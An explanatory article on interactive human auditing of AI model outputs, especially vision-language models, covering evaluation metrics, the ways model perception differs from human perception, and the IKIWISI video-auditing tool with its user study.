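# Interactive human auditing of AI model outputs and how well it works

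## What is an interactive audit of a model's outputs?

In an interactive audit, a person tests an AI model by giving it an input, examining the output, and using that output to choose the next input. This person, the auditor, looks for mismatches, where the output differs from what people perceive or understand. The method suits any system that returns an answer, from a web-page filter to a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text.

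Suppose an auditor gives a vision-language model a photograph of a city street and asks which objects it shows. The model lists a bus, two cyclists, a traffic light and a bench. The auditor can't find a bench, but sees a bus shelter at the edge of the picture. Shelters usually have benches, so the model may be adding objects that tend to appear together. To test this, the auditor crops out the shelter and asks again. If the bench disappears from the list, that supports the explanation, and similar results with a few more photographs of shelters without benches would strengthen it. If the bench stays, something else is the cause, maybe a low wall, and the auditor needs another guess.

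An interactive audit is a repeated cycle. The auditor forms an expectation about the model under audit (the target model) and sends a probe, an input chosen to test that expectation. The auditor then inspects the output, judges whether it is acceptable, revises their idea of how the model behaves, and records the result. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes two loops that feed each other. In one, the auditor searches for failures, and in the other, the auditor works the findings into a mental model of the system. People change their minds about what counts as a failure as they see more cases, so Rastogi and colleagues added a "Not Sure" option to their auditing tool and a folder for revisiting those cases.

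### How it differs from other kinds of testing

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives a common definition of an algorithm audit: repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and effects. A script that sends ten thousand prewritten queries would meet that definition. An interactive audit is narrower, because a person chooses each query after seeing the output of the last one.

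The main difference from a benchmark is that an auditor can choose each question based on the model's earlier answers, whereas a benchmark's questions are fixed before the test begins. POPE, a standard test of whether vision-language models report objects that are absent, consists of six questions of the form "Is there a bench in the image?" for each of 500 photographs. Every model faces the same questions, so the scores are comparable, but there is no way to follow up when a model reports a bench that isn't there. Two auditors who follow up on the same mistake may go on to find quite different things, and the share of their questions that the model gets wrong is not an error rate, because they were looking for failures. POPE also becomes less useful as models improve. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found that many models already answered more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions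 correctly.

Studying a model's internals requires access to its code or learned parameters, and usually a specialist to interpret them. An audit of outputs requires only permission to send inputs, so it can be done on a closed commercial model and by an auditor with no technical training. However, it provides evidence only about the model's behaviour, and the auditor has to guess at the causes. The shelter may trigger the bench, for example, but the auditor has not seen the mechanism.

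Reviewing logs means waiting for errors to turn up, which may take a very long time if they are rare. In *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper that became a journal article in 2015, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost estimated the reading required for a filter that detects hate speech on web pages. Less than 0.1% of pages contain any. If the filter is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter missed, and will also see about 1,000 false alarms.

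### Where the practice comes from

Attenberg and colleagues paid crowdworkers to search for web pages that would fool two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. The first design did poorly, largely because it was not interactive. Workers waited minutes or hours for a human verdict and could not tell whether they were doing well. The next version showed the classifier's output immediately. Workers then went for the easier errors, harmless pages that the classifier flagged, so the researchers split the task and asked separately for offensive pages that the classifier judged benign. In the last version, the bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents a page.

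The pay scale reflected a distinction that later work on auditing adopted, between "known unknowns", the errors a model makes when it is unsure, and "unknown unknowns", the errors it makes when it is confident. A model's builders can find the first kind by checking low-confidence cases, but nobody has a reason to look for the second. The researchers compared the game with the usual procedure of inspecting a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores. For hate speech, inspectors found errors in 9% of the sampled pages, while 27% of the players' submissions exposed one. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the classifier had rated an offensive page benign with 100% confidence.

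These percentages somewhat overstate the players' success, because players saw the classifier's output before deciding whether to submit a page, and the pages they tried and discarded weren't counted. The finding that the players and the random sample turned up different kinds of error holds up better. A new classifier trained on the players' catches could learn to recognise them, which suggests that they formed patterns and weren't just isolated cases, but it did badly on the errors from the random sample. The reverse was also true. Ipeirotis later told the NYU Center for Data Science that the players had an advantage because machine learning assumes a closed world, limited to the data at hand, whereas people can think of cases missing from that data.

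Crowdworkers in that game followed someone else's plan, but users can also start an audit themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases that began when people using a product noticed something wrong. In one case, from September 2020, a Twitter user saw that the site's automatic preview of a wide picture showed only the lighter-skinned of two people. He posted the picture again with left and right reversed, and the preview showed the same person. Others joined in. To test whether the algorithm favoured one politician's red tie over another's blue tie, a user swapped the ties, and the preview did not change. This is the same loop, spread over thousands of people. Its weak point was recording, because in all the cases Shen and colleagues studied closely, users had no good way to keep track of each other's findings.

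### Three yardsticks

An auditor can judge a model's output against ground truth, human perception or the system's purpose. Ground truth consists of labels that people have accepted as correct. The second standard is whether a person looking at the same input would agree with the output. *IKIWISI* (Islam, Reza and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses this standard to judge models on videos without labels. The third is what the system was meant to do. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes the user's task as verifying that the output fulfils the intention behind the request. Purpose is often the hardest of the three to define because people state it incompletely. In the paper's example, a request for a to-do app leaves open the programming language, the platform and most of the features.

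An incident in the Chinese city of Ningbo in November 2018 shows how the yardsticks differ. Cameras there caught jaywalkers, and a large street screen displayed their faces. One day the screen showed the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the appliance maker Gree Electric. Li in the *South China Morning Post* and Tang (2018) in Caixin Global reported that the camera had picked her up from an advertisement on the side of a bus.

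The system identified her face correctly, so it was right when checked against a list of identities. But anyone on the pavement would have seen that the face was in a picture on a bus. The system was meant to catch people crossing on red, and nobody in the picture was doing that. A test of face matching alone would have counted the case as a success. The same test would have exposed the error if the labels had said "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", so the usefulness of ground truth depends on which question someone chose to label.

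A model can also be right when its output doesn't match what a person sees. For example, an infrared camera that detects a pedestrian on an unlit road is correct according to both its labels and its purpose, even though a bystander sees only darkness. A mismatch with human perception is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may not be a model error.

### Counting hits and misses

When labels do exist, a few standard counts summarise how well a model did. Say the auditor of the street photograph asks about 20 objects, 10 of which are there, and gets these answers:

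| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 8 true positives (TP) | 4 false positives (FP) |
| Model answers "no" | 2 false negatives (FN) | 6 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 8/12 or 0.67. Recall is the share of present objects that the model detected, TP / (TP + FN), here 8/10 or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two:

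F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 16/22 ≈ 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so excellent recall cannot make up for very poor precision, or the reverse. True negatives do not affect it, so if an auditor asked about a hundred more absent objects and the model correctly answered "no" each time, F1 would not change.

Errors in the labels carry over into all of these numbers. If one of the four false positives is really a person behind a shop window whom the original labeller overlooked, correcting the label changes the counts to 9 true positives, 3 false positives and 2 misses, and raises F1 to 0.78 without any change in the model.

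Neuhaus and Hein measured this effect on POPE. Two people re-examined all 500 photographs and agreed on new labels. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% were labeled wrongly and another 13.8% were ambiguous; for the "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. For example, a kite carried over someone's shoulder was labeled as an umbrella, and people standing behind glass were left out. It was unclear whether a teddy bear counted as a "bear". Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions, and rescored 17 open-weight models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place on average F1, even though its score rose from 90.1% to 91.3%, while Ovis2-4B rose from third place to first, with its score going from 89.9% to 94.2%. Ground truth for pictures is a record of what earlier people perceived, so a careful auditor can find mistakes in it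 as well as in the model.

### Why checking rests on shared perception

In the short position paper *People and AI See Things Differently*, Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman (2019) use examples to argue that such checking is necessary and to explain what it depends on.

People and machines differ first in what they sense, and machines can detect signals that people cannot. Amazon's Echo speakers once began laughing unprompted because, according to Amazon, they had detected the command "Alexa, laugh" in rooms that seemed quiet. People, in turn, notice things that a model's training left out. For example, a classifier may learn to identify huskies by the snow around them, while a person would look at the dog.

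These differences give users wrong mental models. A driver in a semi-autonomous car can easily assume that the car detects anything in plain view. Many such cars at the time tracked moving objects but ignored stationary ones, which led to serious crashes when something like a stopped fire truck was in the way. A driver who knew about this limitation could have taken over in time. Too little trust can also cause harm. Amershi and colleagues point to fatal collisions in which pilots disregarded systems that had far more sensor data than the pilots did.

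The same differences make it useful for a person to check a model's outputs, provided that people and machines make mistakes on different cases. Amershi and colleagues think this likely but do not test it. They cite a simulated partnership in breast cancer diagnosis that cut human error by as much as 85%, assuming the pair could always tell whose answer to follow. Most of that result depends on the assumption, but an auditor is still trying to find out whose answer to follow.

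They conclude that a person can check a machine only through what both can perceive. A tumour detector may rely on features that no pathologist uses, but it can mark the suspect region on the slide for the pathologist to examine. A car may sense the road by laser, but it can outline each detected object on a screen. If a fire truck has no outline, the driver can see that the car has missed it.

Checking works only under certain conditions. The auditor needs enough evidence, such as the photograph in the street scene example; the model's description alone would not be enough. The auditor also needs enough time, which a radiologist reading a scan usually has and a driver taking back the wheel may not. They must trust the model about as much as it deserves, since an auditor in awe of it may talk themselves into seeing a bench that isn't there. Finally, the model's behaviour must stay the same.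 Retraining can reduce the total number of errors and still introduce new ones on cases the old version handled correctly, so an audit's findings apply only to the version audited.

The last condition is that the question has an answer someone can observe. People can see whether there is a bench in a picture, but they can't observe whether a defendant will reoffend at the time a court wants to know. Other questions fall in between because they have a definite answer that people may be unable to reach. Terry and colleagues give the extreme case of a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and reported that they could not certify it.

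## How does what a model perceives differ from what people perceive?

When people can see the answer to a probe, an auditor can sort mismatches by how the output differs from what they see. The output may include an object that isn't there, omit one that is, reflect general knowledge instead of the picture, or leave out something odd that a person would notice at once. Other mismatches appear only with extra measurement or many trials, such as when the model relies on a different part of the scene than people do, fails on different blurred or noisy images, or responds differently to an illusion. Sometimes the person is wrong. The difference can also be useful, because a person and a model together can catch more than either would alone.

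### Objects added and objects missed

*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, 2026) defines one measure for invented objects and another for missed ones. The hallucination rate is the share of object types in the model's description that are absent from the scene, averaged over all images. If a model lists a bus, cyclists, a traffic light and a bench, and only the bench is absent, that image scores 1/4. The critical omission rate is the share of images in which the model leaves out at least one type of safety-critical object, such as pedestrians or traffic signs. A description that includes the cyclist and the traffic sign but omits the pedestrian counts the same as one that omits all three.

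A free description is a weak test of what a model can detect, because people also leave things out when they describe a street. Cheng and Li therefore also ask directly whether a pedestrian is visible. Models answer such direct questions fairly well on clear photographs. In Neuhaus and Hein's 2025 test, many of the open-weight models got fewer than one in ten POPE questions, which ask whether an object is in the image, wrong, both when the object was present and when it was absent. An auditor can run the same check by asking about a "spy object" that they know is absent. In video, they can also look for objects that the model reports in one frame but not in a nearly identical one.

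Poor visibility makes images harder for models to interpret. Cheng and Li took street scenes from Cityscapes, a set of driving images with a label on every pixel, and added motion blur, darkness or a rectangle hiding up to a quarter of the picture. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which score how well a picture fits a phrase, and Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that writes its answers. They report that the models invented objects and missed pedestrians and signs even when a separate pixel-labeling program lost only moderate accuracy. In the dark scenes, the program's loss was moderate only at the mildest setting, where its average overlap with the true labels fell from 77% to 73%. In the two darker settings, the overlap fell to 48% and 26%.

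Some of these misses may not be model errors, because both rates compare the model's answer with the original, clear picture. If the rectangle covers the only pedestrian, the omission rate counts a miss even though no person could see the pedestrian either. An auditor looking at the same degraded picture as the model would find no mismatch.

### Answers taken from memory

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered one feature in images of familiar things. They added a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to dogs and other mammals, and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also removed pieces from chessboards and changed the number of stars or stripes on national flags. People checked every generated image and threw out any that were unclear. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", because earlier tests had often included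 a misleading statement in the question.

The test covered five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. All five answered correctly on every unaltered picture, but their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17.05%, with o4-mini the highest at 20.25%. They counted the legs correctly for 1.01% of the three-legged birds and 2.50% of the five-legged mammals.

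Vo and colleagues found that 75.70% of answers gave the usual number for the subject, such as two legs for a bird. These made up roughly nine in ten of the wrong answers, whereas a model that simply couldn't count would have spread its errors more widely. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, which suggests that the surroundings had been prompting the familiar answer. Writing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% with longer reasoning, then fell as the models used still more.

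Knowledge from training causes only some of these errors. Vo and colleagues also drew grids of dots or tally marks in a regular pattern invented for the test, then changed a single cell. The models often gave the number that would have fit the pattern in that cell. They could not have memorised these grids, so the wrong number must have come from the rest of the picture.

An auditor who used only ordinary photographs would miss this fault, since every model scored 100% on them. A useful test needs images that contradict common knowledge. *CounterCount* (2026) uses such images in its counting tests, where the typical number of ears or wheels conflicts with what a particular part of the image shows. The scores above are from models of early 2025, so an auditor would have to rerun the test on anything newer.

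Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, offer an explanation for such failures and argue that larger models alone will not remove them. A typical vision-language model joins a vision model to a language model through an adapter, often just a linear map. Each model represents a concept as a vector, a list of numbers. A linear map can translate all the concepts only if every sum that holds among the vision vectors also holds among the language vectors. For example, if the vision vector for "zebra" equals the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the same must be true of the language vectors.

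To test this condition, Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and tried 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Language models placed the right answer among their ten nearest candidates more than 75% of the time, while vision models did so less than 45% of the time. Similarity scores also differ between the two kinds of model. For example, two bird photographs with almost identical captions had a caption similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same, and an image similarity of −0.06.

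Vision-language models built from better-matched halves showed fewer failures, which supports the explanation but is only a correlation. Some of the analogies concern countries and cities, which photographs convey badly, as Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge. A vision model's trouble with "Paris is to France as London is to the UK" does little to explain why a model miscounts the legs on a chicken.

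### Oddities overlooked

Five-legged dogs are artificial, but *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models also miss strange things in real scenes. Its 361 photographs and screenshots come from Reddit forums where people post things that look wrong, including safety hazards. Of these images, 309 contain at least one anomaly and 52 contain none. Each model had to describe anything odd, and GPT-4o judged whether its description matched one written by people. GPT-4o's judgments were correct for 90% of the 50 pairs checked.

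The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, 51.2%, while five open-weight models scored between 24.9% and 36.7%. A prompt that led GPT-4o through several steps raised its score to 56.6%. When the prompt identified the anomaly and asked why it was odd, the models scored between 81% and 91%. They mostly had the common sense they needed but often failed to notice the anomalies. They did better on surprising or dangerous anomalies and worse on objects in the wrong position and breaks in a pattern.

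False alarms also lowered the F1 scores. GPT-4o reported a missing chair in a picture where every place had one. A Qwen model flagged the star beside an elevator's "1" button, although such a star commonly marks the ground floor. An auditor who didn't know that convention might have wrongly agreed with the model.

Every anomaly in CAVE is one that a person noticed and thought worth posting, so the test favours human perception. If a model found a real oddity that the poster and the annotators had all missed, it would count as a false alarm.

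### Attention placed elsewhere

In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) compared 30 licensed drivers with five 2025-generation models on 100 traffic videos, half of which ended in an accident. They cut each video into five overlapping two-second clips, the last ending half a second before the event, and asked after each clip whether an accident was about to happen. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "accident" and "no accident".

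| Seconds before the event | Drivers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | InternVL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 to 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 5.5 to 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 4.5 to 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 3.5 to 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 2.5 to 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

At first the drivers did no better than guessing, and the two commercial models did slightly better. The drivers then improved quickly, while the models hardly improved at all. The drivers' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, also rose from 0.125 in the first clip to 0.766 in the last. On the same scale, the agreement among a model's answers to six wordings of the question stayed below 0.3.

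An eye tracker recorded where the drivers looked. For the open-weight models, Ryu and Wallraven made saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the picture influenced the output. They ranked seven kinds of region, such as vehicles, people and sky, by the attention each received, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. In all five clips, the drivers' rankings agreed with each other more than with InternVL-3's. In four videos the researchers examined closely, the match was good when people kept watching the same things and got worse when they shifted to something new, such as an overpass or an overhead sign.

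There is only weak evidence that the models missed accidents because of misplaced attention. Ryu and Wallraven compared tau between the videos a model handled well and those it handled badly. Only one of six comparisons showed a difference, for ordinary driving under a prompt that told the model what to watch (0.481 against 0.355). The accident videos showed no difference. Highlighting the areas where people had looked raised the commercial models' scores by less than 1%. Gaze data also records where the eyes pointed, whereas saliency maps estimate what affected an answer. A model can attend to different things than people do and still be right, though it may be relying on the wrong cue.

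### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Overall scores can hide mismatches entirely. Two observers who are each right on 90 pictures out of 100 may fail on the same ten pictures or on ten different ones. Error consistency measures this overlap. It is a form of Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

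Observed agreement is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share that their accuracies, p1 and p2, would produce if their errors were unrelated:

expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

For two observers who are each 90% accurate, this comes to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The result then depends on how many of their ten errors they share:

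| Shared errors | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

One more shared error raises κ by 0.11, so the figure means little until an audit has collected a fair number of errors.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The human errors came from three sets of crowdworker labels, and the machine errors came from thirteen image classifiers, all of older design than today's vision-language models. The researchers trained the classifiers on the crowdworkers' imperfect labels for 40,000 pictures and tested them on another 10,000. The three sets of human labels were 81.9% to 82.8% accurate, while the classifiers were 84.5% to 90.0% accurate.

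The classifiers were trained on people's labels, but their mistakes were much more like each other's than like the mistakes people made. This was still true when Liu and colleagues trained the classifiers on labels from different people or built them on different underlying networks.

Liu and colleagues report enough to calculate error consistency (κ), though they do not use the measure themselves. They give the accuracy of an ideal team, a pair that is right whenever either member is right. One classifier was 84.96% accurate, one set of human labels was 81.88% accurate, and an ideal team of the two would be 95.82% accurate. Both were therefore wrong on 4.18% of the pictures and both right on 71.02%. Observed agreement is 0.752 and expected agreement is 0.723, which gives a κ of about 0.1. The same calculation for that classifier and a second one, which was 89.95% accurate, gives a κ of about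 0.56.

Only the classifier was right on 13.94% of the pictures, and only the person was right on 10.86%. Among these pictures, an auditor who counted every disagreement as a model error would have been wrong more than half the time. The classifiers were more accurate than single human labels, but a majority vote of the three human labels was 90.97% accurate, better than any of the classifiers.

The difference between people and machines was also useful in practice. Liu and colleagues replaced the classifier's answer with a person's whenever the classifier's confidence was low. For the classifier in the example, this raised accuracy by 5.09 points, compared with 2.37 points from the best machine partner. The method helps only when the classifier is unsure, so it doesn't catch the confident errors that Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find.

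### Breakdown under blur, noise and distortion

Distorted pictures produce more errors to compare, but the strengths of different distortions aren't measured on a common scale. A certain amount of blur may barely affect people, while a seemingly similar loss of contrast makes the picture unreadable. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) solves this by grading each distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy. It uses existing laboratory data in which people sorted pictures into 16 categories under 65 combinations of distortion type and strength, with four people for each combination.

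They first convert accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The difficulty score is then

Δ = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cut accuracy to 70%, a logit of 0.85, would score about −4.6, meaning 4.6 standard deviations below that mean. The scores fell into four bands: little or no difficulty, moderate difficulty, severe difficulty, and distortion so extreme that people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues excluded the last band from their comparison of models because agreement isn't meaningful when nothing in the pictures is recognisable.

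They then compared people with 31 models: 13 convolutional networks, nine vision transformers and nine models trained on pictures with text. The last group were all CLIP or BLIP models, so the results do not cover recent conversational models. The models trained with text had the most humanlike errors overall. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were under moderate distortion, but vision transformers were closer under severe distortion. With heavy blur or noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. An auditor who had tested only mildly distorted pictures would therefore have picked the wrong type of model for severe distortion.

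No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. People also agreed less with each other as the pictures got harder, which limits what one auditor can conclude. On a badly degraded picture, a second person might well disagree with the auditor too.

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right, so Xu and colleagues added a second measure, misclassification agreement. It measures how often two observers gave the same wrong label to pictures they both got wrong, again correcting for chance. When contrast was low, people and models often mislabeled the same pictures but gave different wrong labels. Other distortions created misleading cues that led people and models to the same wrong label.

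*VisAlign*, an earlier dataset by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), uses 900 images to test whether models recognize ten mammals and decline to answer when none of them is shown. Some images show one of the mammals clearly, some show none, and others are cropped or degraded. For each cropped or degraded image, the researchers collected 134 human answers, and a model does well if its probabilities match the spread of those answers.

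Lee and colleagues measured the gap using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 60% of people say "elephant" and 40% decline to answer, a model that is 100% sure of "elephant" has a distance of √(1 − √0.6), or about 0.47, even if the picture shows an elephant. None of the methods they tried on the classifiers of the time solved the problem.

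The correct answer in VisAlign sometimes depends on the task's rules. Most people would call a drawing of a giraffe a giraffe, but a model should decline to label it because the task covers only realistic photographs. The same problem arose when the Ningbo camera correctly matched a face on a bus.

### Different responses to illusions

Visual illusions cause people to misjudge what is in a picture. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares on a chequered board are the same colour, but a shadow makes one look darker. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) built 1,600 tests from 100 illusion images and gave them to four model families from 2022 and 2023 (OFA, Unified-IO, LLaVA and InstructBLIP). They called an answer humanlike if the model reported a difference where people see one, even though the pixels are identical.

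Most answers were not humanlike, but many weren't accurate either. The models often failed to recognise that two objects were identical even in a plain picture with no illusion, and Zhang and colleagues excluded those cases. Larger models tended to answer more like people, although the correlations are based on only four sizes each of OFA and Unified-IO.

The better response depends on the model's purpose. A model that measures paint colours should report that the squares match. But if a user asks a household robot to point to "the darker square", the user means the one that looks darker, and a robot that sees both squares as the same shade cannot follow the request.

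Famous illusions have another weakness as probes, because models may have learned the answers. Vo and colleagues tested their five 2025 models on six classic illusions and on altered versions in which the usual answer was false. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles appear to differ in size because of the circles around them, and in the altered version their sizes really do differ. The models favoured the well-known answers and scored no better than chance overall. Half of the images were originals and half were altered, so a model that always gave the well-known answer would have scored exactly 50%. An auditor who showed that model only the originals would have seen a perfect score and might have concluded that it was immune to illusions.

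## How can people audit a model when there is no answer key?

Vo and colleagues could count their models' errors because they knew how many legs each altered dog had. Someone choosing a model to describe their own street has no such answers, and compiling them takes a long time. In *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024), researchers labeled 31 short video clips for 90 objects, from crosswalks to overhanging branches. Labeling took 5 to 7 minutes for the first frame of a clip and about 20 minutes for the whole clip. At least two people labeled each clip, so it took about 20 hours of work before anyone could score a model.

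The same research group then built IKIWISI, short for "I Know It When I See It", for videos that nobody has labeled. Islam and colleagues intended it for the sighted companions of blind people, who may know nothing about AI but still want to find out whether a model is reliable enough to help someone walk down a street.

### From video frames to a rating

An auditor starts by choosing a model and a clip. IKIWISI displays up to 16 still frames from the clip. The auditor then picks up to 16 objects to test, usually ones visible in several frames. The tool draws a grid with a column for each frame and a row for each object. A cell is green if the model reported the object in that frame and red if it did not.

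The colours show what the model answered, so a red cell may well be correct. On a street with no benches, the correct row for "bench" is entirely red. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to associate green with right and red with wrong, and that this could affect their judgement.

Pointing at a cell highlights the matching frame, which the auditor can click to enlarge. If the model's answer is wrong, the auditor clicks the cell to switch its colour, and a bar chart beside the grid counts the corrections for each frame. These clicks change only the display, so when participants tried to correct every error, the researchers reminded them that the model itself had not improved. Corrections also make the grid tidier than the model's original answers, so an auditor who ignores the bar chart may credit the model with their own corrections. Finally, the auditor gives a rating from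 0% (random answers) to 100% (near-perfect accuracy), in steps of ten.

The prototype allowed less follow-up than a live audit would. The models took 6 to 27 seconds to process each frame, so Islam and colleagues collected all the answers beforehand for the fixed list of 90 objects. Auditors could choose which answers to look at next, but they couldn't crop a frame or reword a question to find out why the model made a mistake.

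### Spy objects

An expert who tried an early version of IKIWISI suggested adding objects that never appear in the video. The auditor marks such a spy object with an asterisk, and its row should be entirely red. Any green cell is a false detection, which the auditor can see without opening the frame. This test uses the same kind of question as POPE, but about the auditor's own video.

A spy object can reveal a fault that barely lowers the F1 score. Suppose an auditor picks five objects that are visible in all ten frames of a clip of a summer street, and the model answers "yes" to everything. Its F1 score is 1.0. Adding snow as a spy object produces ten false detections, but F1 falls only to 100/110, or 0.91. In the grid, the same ten errors form a solid green row for snow.

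The method works only if the auditor is sure that the object is absent. Islam and colleagues suggested turnstiles, snow, hoses and flush doors, but some of their participants did not know what a turnstile was and found flush doors confusing.

Spy objects also reveal only false detections. This suited two of the models in the study, GPV-1 and BLIP, which report far too many objects. According to *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation*, BLIP found 83% of the objects present in the labeled clips, but only 34% of its detections were correct. For GPV-1, the figures were 81% and 23%, so it reported objects about three and a half times as often as they occurred.

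The Recognize Anything Model, which the same researchers tested but did not include in IKIWISI, had the opposite fault. It could name only 54 of the 90 objects, and although 82% of its detections were correct, it found just 27% of the objects present. Its F1 score of 0.41 was about as poor as GPV-1's 0.35 and BLIP's 0.48, but an auditor relying on spy objects would have found little wrong with it.

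### Why the grid shows one model at a time

Six people, four of them experts in machine learning or computer vision, helped choose the design over three pilot sessions. In the first session, they compared sketches of six kinds of chart. The strongest alternative to the grid was a series of confusion matrices, tables that show how often a model mistakes one kind of object for another. The experts liked the detail, but the group thought people without training would struggle to read the tables. A confusion matrix also requires true labels, which IKIWISI's users don't have.

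For the second session, Islam and colleagues built two prototypes, each with two grids side by side. One showed two models' answers about the same objects. Participants had trouble keeping track of matching cells across the grids and found the comparison tiring. The other showed a single model's answers. Its left grid covered objects the auditor could see, and its right grid covered objects they could not. Green meant the model agreed with the auditor, so it stood for "present" on the left and "absent" on the right. Participants had to reverse what the colours meant as they moved between the grids, and some forgot what "agreement" and "disagreement" referred to.

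A single grid with fixed colours solved both problems, but it has drawbacks. An auditor has to rate two models one after the other and compare them from memory. The colours also carry less information than in the rejected prototype, where an all-green display meant that the model and the auditor agreed about everything. In the final version, an all-green row means only that the model gave the same answer every time.

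### What the study found

Fifteen sighted people took part in the main study, seven of whom worked in AI research or industry. Each person rated five models on five clips per model, which gave 375 ratings. Three of the five were real models (GPV-1, BLIP and GPT-4V). For comparison, Islam and colleagues added a program that flipped a coin for every cell and another that gave the researchers' own labels. Participants saw numbers in place of the models' names and never saw an F1 score. Nobody in the study tried to repair a model with what the auditors had found.

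People use rating scales differently, so the researchers subtracted each person's average from their ratings and rescaled the differences to run from 0 to 1 across the whole group. For example, if those differences ranged from −60 to +50 points, a rating 20 points above the person's average would become (20 + 60)/110, or about 0.73, so a normalised rating of 0.73 doesn't mean "73% reliable".

The coin-flipper had the lowest median, 0.32, and the true labels had the highest, 0.73. For the three real models, ratings rose with the models' F1 scores on all 90 objects, and a linear fit to those scores explained 90% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.90). When Islam and colleagues instead used F1 scores on just the objects each participant had chosen, R² was 0.83.

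Participants were also better than F1 at recognising the coin-flipper. A coin-flipper reports half of the objects that are present, and the share of its detections that are correct equals the share of cells in which the objects really appear. If that share is p, its expected F1 score is roughly

p / (p + 0.5)

This is 0.29 when the chosen objects appear in a fifth of the cells and 0.67 when they appear in all of them. A model that guesses at random therefore scores fairly well if the auditor picks only objects that are always in view. Participants' ratings did not rise with these scores (R² was 0.04), probably because participants could see the disorder in the grid.

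Participants usually needed less than two minutes to judge the coin-flipper. They also judged the best models quickly but took longer on mediocre ones. The researchers had advised starting with four to six objects, but participants who were unsure added more, sometimes over ten, and one used all 16.

### How patterns steered inspection

Participants checked only some of the cells. Islam and colleagues studied screen recordings, cursor movements and participants' comments, and found that the pattern around a cell largely determined whether anyone looked at it.

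Participants had a good impression of a row of a single colour before they checked it. They typically compared its first one or two cells with the frames and moved on. A single odd cell, such as one red in a row of greens, drew everyone's attention. If the odd answer was right, people's confidence in the model rose sharply, and one participant said this reassured him more than correct answers elsewhere. If it was wrong, some people excused it because the rest of the row was uniform.

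When several odd cells formed an "island", participants looked at the frames just before and after it to see what had changed. In islands longer than five cells, they usually checked only the first one or two. When a whole area switched frequently between red and green, it formed a checkerboard, and participants quickly concluded that the model was poor.

A checkerboard pattern is good reason to distrust a model's answers because random guessing looks similar. On average, a model that chose yes or no by coin flip would change its answer 7.5 times in a row of 16 frames and produce one uniform row in 32,768. A uniform row is therefore strong evidence against coin-flipping, but it doesn't show that the model is right. A model that always answers "yes" produces uniform rows, and so does one that answers based on what streets usually contain. Frequent switching can also be correct, for instance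 when a pedestrian keeps disappearing behind parked cars.

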